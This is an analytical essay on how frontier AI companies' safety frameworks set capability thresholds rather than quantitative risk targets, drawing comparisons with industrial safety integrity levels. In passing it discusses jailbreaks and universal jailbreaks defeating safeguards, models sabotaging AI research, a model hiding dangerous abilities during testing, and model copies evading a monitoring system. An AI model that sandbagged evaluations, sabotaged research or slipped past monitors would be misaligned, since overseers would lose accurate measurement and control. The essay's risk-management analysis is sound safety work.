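| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security | As above | As above |
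| Google DeepMind: both areas | Minimal capabilities needed for severe harm | Mitigation approach and recommended security level | "Severe harm" | "Heightened risk" |

The figures in the triggers measure ability, cost or speed. For example, Anthropic's trigger requires that its model be able to replace the researchers at no more than five times their cost. None of the entries contains a probability of harm or a failure rate that a safeguard must meet.

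Anthropic's rule about classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers, comes closest to a reliability standard. The company promises to keep them at least as robust as the version it first used. The French railway test similarly required a new system to be at least as good as an existing one, but the existing railway had a known accident record. Nobody has a comparable record of how many attacks the first classifiers prevented.

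For more capable models, Anthropic recommends that well-resourced attackers be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" them (get around their safeguards). "Unlikely" leaves the same gap here as in the 2023 policy, and "reliably" adds another.

The policy has also lost some of its earlier resemblance to SILs. Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe the protections of its existing models. It found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and instead asks for a strong argument that the danger is contained. This leaves room for better safeguards than anyone can specify today, but it removes the fixed set of measures that a level once stood for.

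Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in the scale of training, between a model that passed its tests and the point where it would become dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not yet support a precise one. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy updates page that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company judged the danger minimal at the time but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

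### Severity in figures, likelihood in words

OpenAI considers a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe. A single incident qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The company therefore works with two definitions. It wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of the California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. That document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is at least 20 times higher for harm to people and 100 times higher for financial damage. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the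 California law but would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold to give the worst risks enough attention, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It handles the California definition in separate documents. The policy does set a benchmark for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which is events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

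These definitions give a number of deaths but no tolerable frequency, while functional safety starts with both. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites paired 50 or more deaths with a frequency of once in 5,000 years. OpenAI's legal framework instead refers to "foreseeable and material" risks, and Anthropic wants to be sure that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

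Putting a number on "significantly" would help only partly, because the extra risk allowed would still depend on how high the risk was before the model existed. Suppose "significantly" meant a doubling. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1 in 100,000 before the model, a doubling would add another 1 in 100,000. If the chance was 1 in 100, a doubling would add another 1 in 100, which is a thousand times as much extra risk under the same rule.

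Likelihood also plays a small part in how OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. It requires five things of a danger:

- there is a plausible causal path to severe harm
- tests can measure the relevant ability
- the harm would be severe
- the outcome would not be possible with existing tools
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

A danger with a one in ten chance of happening and a danger with a one in a million chance could both meet the criteria. This makes sense for a list of dangers to watch, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on each.

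The companies consider likelihood when they assess a model. OpenAI states that it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and it records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that. But OpenAI's document gives no figure for an acceptable level, and its risk tiers describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly refers to "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Such a determination is a decision about a particular model, not a tolerable-risk limit stated before the model is assessed.

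Anthropic's Risk Reports look at first like an exception. Anthropic announced them as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy requires one every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, then assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require a Risk Report to state a probability, so a report that rated the risk in words could comply. The policy also does not set a level of risk at which the company must stop. If a report put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, a reader would still not know whether Anthropic considered that too high. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment and the plans that follow from it are adequate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive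 (HSE) also lets companies weigh risks against other considerations, but it first sets a maximum tolerable risk.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic plans to seek outside reviews but requires one only when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one.

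### xAI's numerical limits

In 2025 the AI company xAI published two numerical limits for its models. They had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help that they should refuse. They also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie.

The first limit resembles a probability of failure on demand (PFD). A safeguard that fails 1 time in 20 has a PFD of 0.05, which would put it in the SIL 1 band. But xAI's figure is an average over a set of test questions, and attackers can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 differently worded requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance would be higher for someone who found a wording that always worked.

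The limit also leaves out how often people make such requests. At a 5% failure rate, ten serious requests a year would lead to one dangerous answer every two years, and 10,000 would lead to 500 a year. Some of those answers might be useless to an attacker, and others might help kill thousands of people. To turn the limit into a risk target, xAI would have had to estimate the number of attempts and their consequences, state how much harm it would tolerate, and derive the permitted failure rate from those figures.

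The dishonesty limit is even further from being a risk target. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have met it. The harm such a model would do depends on where people use it and what they trust it with, and a MASK score measures neither.

Numbers like these still have some value because an outsider can repeat the test and find that a model fails, whereas a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" is hard to check. They set a standard for the model's behaviour, just as a factory might limit the share of faulty parts without working out how many accidents they would cause.

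### Outside assessments

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in safety-critical industries. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

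Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative risk tolerance, which SaferAI listed among the most serious gaps. Most also did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The 52% figure suggests that copying the leader would not be enough, because on many criteria no company did what the assessors wanted.

The assessment is good evidence of what the documents contained, but it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and does not measure what the companies do. Its criteria come from industries that use risk targets, so a low score confirms that AI companies work differently from those industries. Showing that they would be safer if they worked the same way takes further argument.

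In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also advised companies to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, makes the narrower criticism that OpenAI did not specify the level of assurance its safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An engineer would make the same complaint about a shutdown system whose specification listed a sensor and a valve but no probability of failure on demand (PFD).

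### Two thresholds crossed by judgement

Capability thresholds are supposed to be easier to apply than risk thresholds because companies can test for them. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic declared that they had reached an important threshold, but in both cases testing alone was not enough to settle whether they had.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had this ability. By 1 September the company had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model.

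Treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise is a cautious rule, and OpenAI describes it as a safety margin. But "cannot rule out" does not specify how sure a tester must be that a model lacks an ability. One tester might require 90% confidence and another 99.9%, so they could put the same model in different tiers based on the same results.

The required response was also open to interpretation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller runs and some work on Astra continued under stricter controls.

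OpenAI aims for its new monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Neither figure measures the share of dangerous actions the system would miss, which is needed to work out the remaining risk.

By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the model is Critical for cybersecurity and the first it has released that is High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Customers can conclude from this that the safeguards improved, though perhaps by less than the danger grew.

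Anthropic set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the threshold in April and again in July, when it noted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Under the July version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost. It also crosses if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the previous rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the combined gain is a factor of 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate of progress has doubled when a single year brings a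 gain of 81.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, and had not observed the required effect in current models.

This threshold is less exact than its arithmetic makes it look. Anthropic had to forecast progress, judge how fast it would have been without AI's help, and decide whether automation could plausibly have caused the difference. The policy does not specify how confident the company must be in the forecast. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, its Critical threshold for self-improvement, includes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had tripled could therefore have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither company derives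 its multiple from an amount of risk.

A risk target would have made the speed of progress one input to Anthropic's decision. Suppose the company had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance that its models would sabotage its research and so cause a catastrophe. If it estimated the chance under existing safeguards at 1 in 1,000, it would have needed to cut the risk tenfold, whether progress was running at 1.8 or 2.2 times the old rate. If the estimate was already below the limit, the company could have kept its existing safeguards, even if the rate of progress had more than doubled.

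In its July revision, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it by as much, because the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress. Even without a net speedup, the models would still be doing much of the research and would have the same opportunities to sabotage it. Anthropic has a separate threshold for such misaligned systems, and that threshold also has no figure for likelihood.

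Even with the target, the decision would have required judgement. Somebody would have had to come up with the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is probably harder to defend than a forecast of progress. The target would have helped most after the threshold was crossed, by giving Anthropic a way to tell whether the measures in its policy were enough. Those measures are ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development and better tests.

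### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

The most practical reason to define tiers by capability is that companies can test capabilities, and OpenAI tracks a danger only if the relevant capabilities can be tested. The likelihood of an attack also depends on who wants to carry one out, what else they need, and how well others defend themselves, none of which a company can test in-house.

OpenAI explains that many capability tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. Some can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it.

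Another reason is the lack of past disasters to count. OpenAI observes that experience with earlier models is a good guide to existing risks, but that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. Aviation regulators could start from a recorded rate of one serious accident per million flight-hours. AI developers have no similar record of AI-assisted pandemics, and waiting for one would mean acting too late.

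Thresholds also help get work done inside a company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies, says one goal was to make developers move urgently on safeguards. If a company may not train a model with a certain ability until certain protections are ready, its staff have a concrete deadline. An annual probability of catastrophe would be a poor substitute, since few engineers could tell from it what to build next.

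Developers doubt that anyone can yet analyse AI as rigorously as older technologies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls the structured safety arguments used in other industries an "aspirational north star". OpenAI attributes the difficulty to complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. Anthropic likewise says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need.

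These are good reasons to use capability as an early warning, but weaker reasons to leave the tolerable risk unstated. HSE based its limit for workers on death rates in existing jobs, so setting the limit did not depend on being able to analyse a particular reactor. A developer could likewise decide how much risk it was prepared to impose on the public before knowing how much risk its model posed.

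A developer that set an explicit risk limit might have to admit that it could not show its models met the limit. That would be uncomfortable for a company with products to sell, and may be partly why the limits are missing, though no developer gives this as a reason. Anthropic's request for a "strong argument" avoids the problem because each developer decides what counts as strong. The company concedes that developers may differ greatly over what good risk assessment looks like, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge whether the arguments are adequate.

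## How a risk target could set an AI capability tier

A developer that has stated a tolerable risk still needs a way to turn it into a tier. Researchers published three proposals for doing this in 2024 and 2025. The proposals lead to arithmetic much like the calculation for a safety function, but its assumptions fit some AI dangers much better than others.

### Three proposals

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two uses for a risk threshold. A company can compare each model's estimated risk with the threshold, as companies in other industries usually do. Or it can use the risk threshold to set its capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, and then test models only for capabilities. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they consult their safety goals before imposing new general requirements on power plants.

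To set a capability threshold this way, a company or regulator first defines the risk threshold. Analysts then build risk models, which trace the steps from a system's properties to a harm. They would probably start with a few key scenarios, because it is hard to list every way a general-purpose technology might cause harm. Finally, they look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the company added safeguards. Koessler and colleagues found that companies already did some risk modelling, but mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it.

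They do not want the calculation to decide the matter alone, because the estimates behind it are unreliable. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. A risk threshold that a company can set aside like this may not constrain it much unless it has to publish its reasons.

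*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) added a measurable standard for the safeguards. A company would pair a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a hacking test, with a "key control indicator", such as how many times a month users get around the safeguards. The risk model connects both indicators to the tolerable risk, so setting any two of the three determines the third. If the company cannot make its safeguards good enough, it would have to stop development until it can.

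Campos and colleagues give an example, which they call fictional, based on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. If a model scores 60%, the company must reach level 3 on a scale of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede that such links between scores, protections and risk are still hard to establish. They would also let a developer treat its tolerable risk as a budget. A company that wanted to build a strong programming model could allot more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers.

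In June 2025, Caputo, Campos and colleagues reported in *Risk Tiers* on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They proposed defining tiers by expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Where the numbers are too uncertain, they would use scenarios instead. A model would be in the top tier if a chosen harmful scenario could happen in full, and in a lower tier if only part of it could. They would use capability tiers only as a last resort, for risks that suit neither approach.

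Under this scheme a model can move up a tier without becoming more capable. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, or a skilled terrorist group emerges, the expected harm rises and the company has to add safeguards. The memo also calls for safety buffers, so that a borderline model does not end up in too low a tier. The buffers would be larger in the higher tiers and where measurement is poorer.

No developer appears to have adopted any of the three proposals in full. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites all three but finds that companies still mainly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, often without a safety margin.

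The most detailed check is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of twelve company frameworks. Besides the missing risk tolerances, it found that no company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, or above 50% for showing that its capability thresholds and safeguards together kept the risk tolerable. SaferAI graded the companies against the scheme of Campos and colleagues, which it had also published, so the low scores are direct evidence that companies were not following that scheme.

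In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm but considers them hard to implement because historical data is lacking. It calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise".

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes combining capability tiers with a risk limit. A system's tier depends mainly on how many of three traits (autonomy, generality and intelligence) it has to a high degree. A system with two of them is in Tier 2, and its developer must show national authorities that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. The risk limit therefore determines how good the safeguards must be, but not where the tier begins.

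### A derivation with invented numbers

A risk target can determine both. In an example with invented numbers, a regulator tolerates one mass-casualty event in 100,000 years from the misuse of a particular model. The target, T, is then 0.00001 events a year. People make ten serious attempts a year to cause such an event (d = 10), and without safeguards the model would add u to each attempt's chance of success.

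Without safeguards, the model would cause d × u extra events a year. If the safeguards fail in a fraction p of attempts, it would cause d × u × p. To keep this within the target, the failure probability must satisfy:

p ≤ T ÷ (d × u)

This is the same division that gave the reliability of the gas plant's shutdown, with d × u as the unprotected frequency.

| Added chance of success per attempt (u) | Extra events per year without safeguards | Tolerable failure probability (p) |
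|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1 (no safeguard needed) |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The top row sets the capability threshold. A model that adds at most one in a million to each attempt's chance of success meets the target without safeguards, and a more capable model needs them.

The regulator could then draw further boundaries at u = 0.0001 and u = 0.01. The safeguards for a tier have to be good enough for the most capable model in it. They would have to fail no more than once in 100 attempts in the lower tier, and no more than once in 10,000 in the upper tier. A developer could release a model above the upper tier only with better safeguards than these.

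The formula can also set a capability limit from a given level of safeguards. If the best safeguards a company can build fail once in 1,000 attempts, the most capable model it may release has u = 0.00001 ÷ (10 × 0.001) = 0.001. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and developers can more easily limit what their models can do.

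The result is very sensitive to u. Suppose testers estimate u at 0.0001 when it is really 0.01. They would accept safeguards that fail once in 100 attempts, although the target requires once in 10,000. This hundredfold error is the difference between SIL 1 and SIL 3. The model would cause 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 extra events a year, or one in 1,000 years instead of one in 100,000. If the testers erred in the other direction, they would demand safeguards a hundred times better than necessary. A hundredfold error in d would have the same effects.

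The regulator must also decide what the target covers. If one target is split equally among ten kinds of attack, each is allowed a tenth of the risk, and the capability threshold for each becomes ten times stricter. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US rocket launches. Regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million separately to explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the permitted total about the same.

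The calculation sets a requirement for the safeguards, and the company must then show that the safeguards meet it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI labs for blurring these two tasks. According to the paper, labs have used the term "safety case" for something that produces targets, whereas a traditional safety case shows that a system meets a target derived from a risk that society tolerates.

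### The premises

The same algebra works well for ordinary business losses. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a company with little supervision. In its invented example, 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, each unsafe action that gets through costs $200, and the company accepts losses of $300,000 a year. The agent takes about 600,000 actions a year, so the expected annual loss without controls is $1.2 million. To bring that down to $300,000, the controls must stop 75% of unsafe actions. Staff who review 600 actions a day would stop only about 31% of them.

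A company can count its agent's actions and find out what past mistakes cost. For catastrophic harm, the derivation depends on four premises that are harder to satisfy:

- Someone can count the serious attempts, and the model does not change their number.
- A model's measured capabilities show how much it adds to each attempt's chance of success.
- Safeguards act on each attempt separately, so one failure does not lead to others.
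- The severity of the event has a known upper bound.

The premise about safeguards fails for any model whose weights the public can download, because users can remove the developer's protections. The probability that the safeguards fail is then close to 1, so in the invented example the developer could release the model only if u was no more than one in a million. An open model would therefore need a much stricter capability limit than one available only through the developer's servers.

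### Misuse in biology

People plan biological attacks in secret, and few have tried one, so a figure such as ten attempts a year would be mostly guesswork. The figure also depends on what counts as an attempt. The closest published counterpart to the derivation is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which counts only cases in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Its model multiplies the expected number of attempts by the chance of success and the expected damage, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system.

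Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of independent attempts per year. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that analysts can choose assumptions that overstate the risk. Assuming a fixed number of attempts, however, would understate the risk if a helpful chatbot encouraged more people to try.

They model safeguards more realistically than a single failure probability would. Testers measure how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and the analysts estimate how many attackers would give up or run out of time. A safeguard could therefore stop most impatient attackers but few determined ones.

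It is also hard to estimate u from capability. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds for the main AI companies from the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm from each success. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number.

A universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a model's answers to any dangerous question, can produce a common-cause failure, like the freezing weather at the gas plant. It violates the assumption that safeguards act on each attempt separately. Take a model with u = 0.0001, whose safeguards fail in 1 of every 100 attempts and so just meet the invented target. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works for everyone all year. The average failure probability rises to about 0.06 (0.05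 + 0.95 × 0.01), six times the limit.

If the developer always fixed the jailbreak within a month, the average would fall to about 0.014, only slightly over the limit. Clymer and colleagues ran simulations with illustrative inputs and found that the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices need time to carry out an attack. A developer that responded within one month would therefore be fast enough. In the upper tier, where safeguards may fail only once in 10,000 attempts, a 5% yearly chance of a month-long jailbreak would exceed the limit about fortyfold.

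Severity is also a problem, because a single target for "mass-casualty events" would apply equally to a local outbreak and a pandemic that kills millions. The regulator could set a lower tolerable frequency for larger events, as HSE and the Dutch authorities did for industrial accidents, but analysts would then need a separate value of u for each size of event.

### Cyberattack

The premises fit cyberattacks better. Caputo and colleagues chose cybersecurity as the domain where numerical tiers are most likely to work, because organisations already report many attacks and AI will probably cause minor harm before it causes major harm. Analysts could use the early incidents to correct their estimates. The severity of most attacks can also be measured in money, although an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill people.

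Counting is still difficult. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, but Anterola and colleagues treat the reported losses as a lower bound on the harm. The number of attempts is also likely to change once a model is available. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a ransomware gang that uses AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages, so it can attack more companies and succeed more often.

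The formula for p leaves out part of this effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without AI criminals make ten serious attempts a year and 1% succeed. With AI they make 40 attempts and 2% succeed. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.8 a year, an increase of 0.7. An analyst who kept the number of attempts at ten would calculate an increase of only 0.1, and would accept safeguards that were seven times too weak. Anterola and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the number of attempts and the success rate separately, with and without AI.

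To relate an AI's capability to an attack's chance of success, Anterola and colleagues use tests in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They multiply the chances of success at each required stage, since an attack fails if any stage fails. Such a test measures some of the relevant skills, but not how often a real attack would succeed. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative and do not think the result should decide whether a company releases a model.

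Safeguards do not act on each cyberattack separately either. An attacker who gets a model to find one flaw in widely used software can exploit that flaw against thousands of victims without using the model again. It would be better to count the flaws that a model reveals, and estimate the total damage from each, than to count the victims.

### Loss of control

The derivation works worst for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, because there is no human attacker whose attempts an analyst could count. An analyst could instead count the tasks the model performs. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the same harm can look improbable per interaction but probable per year. If a model performed a billion tasks a year, a target of 0.00001 catastrophes a year would allow one catastrophe in every 100 trillion tasks. No developer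 could run enough tests to measure such a rate directly.

This risk depends partly on what a model would choose to do, which a capability test doesn't measure. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control. Stelling and colleagues warn that a model might hide dangerous abilities during testing, which would make u look smaller than it was. Safeguards would not fail independently, because copies of a model share the same weights. If one copy found a way past a monitoring system, the others could probably do the same.

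Feakins and colleagues observe that severity appears to be infinite if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe. Any probability above zero would then give infinite expected harm, and every model with such a chance would belong in the top tier. They suggest using the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) principle to avoid this. A regulator could also set a maximum frequency for the catastrophe without assigning it a severity, but the developer would still have to estimate that frequency.

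Proposals and company policies mostly avoid numerical risk limits for loss of control. Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios instead. For AI systems that automate AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the speed of AI progress rather than on expected harm. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and declined to attach explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them.

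### Is the approach worth its difficulties?

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk targets help companies treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets its capability thresholds separately could unknowingly tolerate one disaster every 1,000 years from cyberattacks but only one every 100,000 years from biological weapons. With a common unit, such as expected deaths, it could see the difference and spend its safety budget where it would save more lives.

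They acknowledge that risk estimates would reveal the inconsistency even without a target. Equal targets can also hide unequal risks if the estimate of biological risk might be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the estimate of cyberattack risk by a factor of three. Larger safety buffers for the less certain risks would reduce this problem. But some harms have no natural common unit, and Caputo and colleagues doubt that damage to fundamental rights will ever fit one.

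A target also commits the company in advance. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI, describes a typical argument about a model under ASL-3 protections. One person fears an attack that could kill more than a million people, while the other puts the chance at about 5% and considers that acceptable. They disagree about how likely the attack is and how much risk to accept, and a capability threshold doesn't openly settle either question. If the company had already stated its tolerable risk, others would notice if it raised the limit after seeing an inconvenient estimate.

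Companies would then have an incentive to lower the estimate. In the invented example, a company whose safeguards failed once in 100 attempts could not release a model with u = 0.01. It could release the same model if its experts estimated u at 0.0001, and outsiders might find it hard to prove them wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors each estimate one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen or releasing it. This would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the final estimate.

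SaferAI replies that poor estimates improve once people publish them. It points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were weak but led experts to reveal their methods and refine them under outside criticism. That is a good reason to start publishing estimates, though a weaker reason to rely on the first ones. Nuclear engineers could also learn from the failure records of pumps and valves, but AI developers have nothing similar.

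The third advantage is that a target leaves companies free to choose their safeguards. They could look for cheaper or better ones, and regulators would not lock in today's methods while the technology is changing quickly. A target also shows when a measure is too weak to matter much. Caputo and colleagues imagine a new refusal technique that costs $500,000 and reduces a model's dangerous answers by 10%. To reach a failure probability of 1 in 100, a company would need 44 independent measures like this, at a total cost of $22 million.

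This freedom makes a regulator's work harder. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a company has installed the protections on a fixed list. To check that a company has met a risk target, the regulator would have to examine the company's risk model, and Koessler and colleagues accept that the regulator might need to produce its own estimates. Caputo and colleagues therefore think that mandatory safeguards may be better while the science is immature or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. They suggest that some measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, may be worth requiring whatever they cost.

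## How well the risks from AI can be estimated

Deriving a tier from a risk target requires estimates of how many people will try to cause a harm, how much a model raises their chance of success, and how much damage would follow. SaferAI started with cyberattacks. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), AI is already increasing the danger from cyberattacks, and the field is well suited to measurement.

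### From a test score to a yearly loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI of a given ability, as measured by two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

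No data connect a score on these tests to an attacker's chance of success, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements as numbers. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each factor and each level of AI, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their differences and estimated again.

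Getting estimates from experts takes weeks or months, so the nine experts covered only one scenario. For the rest, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. A computer then drew values at random from the estimated ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to produce a range of yearly losses for each scenario.

The human experts assessed a scenario in which ten criminal gangs attack small and medium-sized companies. The gangs break in through a flaw in a public-facing program, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. Without AI, each gang makes 200 attacks a year, 6.4% succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. The total yearly loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

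The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, all of which must succeed. One step, "initial access", means getting into the company's network. The table shows that step at each stage of the calculation. The AI-assisted figures come from the simulated experts, and the brackets give the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that masters both tests |
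|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench tasks solved | None | 12.5% | All |
| Chance of initial access | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Yearly loss if only this step changed | $102m | $113m | $130m |
| Simulated yearly loss, all factors changed | Not given | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The third row is $102 million multiplied by the new chance of initial access and divided by the old one. If the chance with 2025's AI could be anywhere from 18% to 93%, that uncertainty alone means the $113 million could be anywhere from $30 million to $158 million.

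The bottom row can't be compared with the $102 million baseline, although its first figure looks almost the same, because the two were calculated differently. The baseline is the product of best guesses. The simulated figures are the most common results of multiplying many wide, lopsided ranges, and these tend to be lower than the product of the best guesses. Multiplying the AI-assisted best guesses the same way as the baseline gives about $260 million for the AI of 2025 and $590 million for AI that masters both tests. That suggests a substantial effect, but it is only a rough check because Murray and colleagues consider it statistically unsound to combine best guesses like this.

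The top of the simulated range for 2025's AI is about 200 times the bottom, a spread wider than two SIL bands. A regulator that tolerated $200 million a year in harm from these attacks could not tell whether 2025's models were well within the limit or exceeded it almost ninefold.

The range also measures something different from what some risk targets limit. It describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, whereas Campos and colleagues' fictional target was a less than 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer that kind of figure, and that rare, very costly attacks need separate modelling.

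The AI of 2025 increased the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, which were espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to AI.

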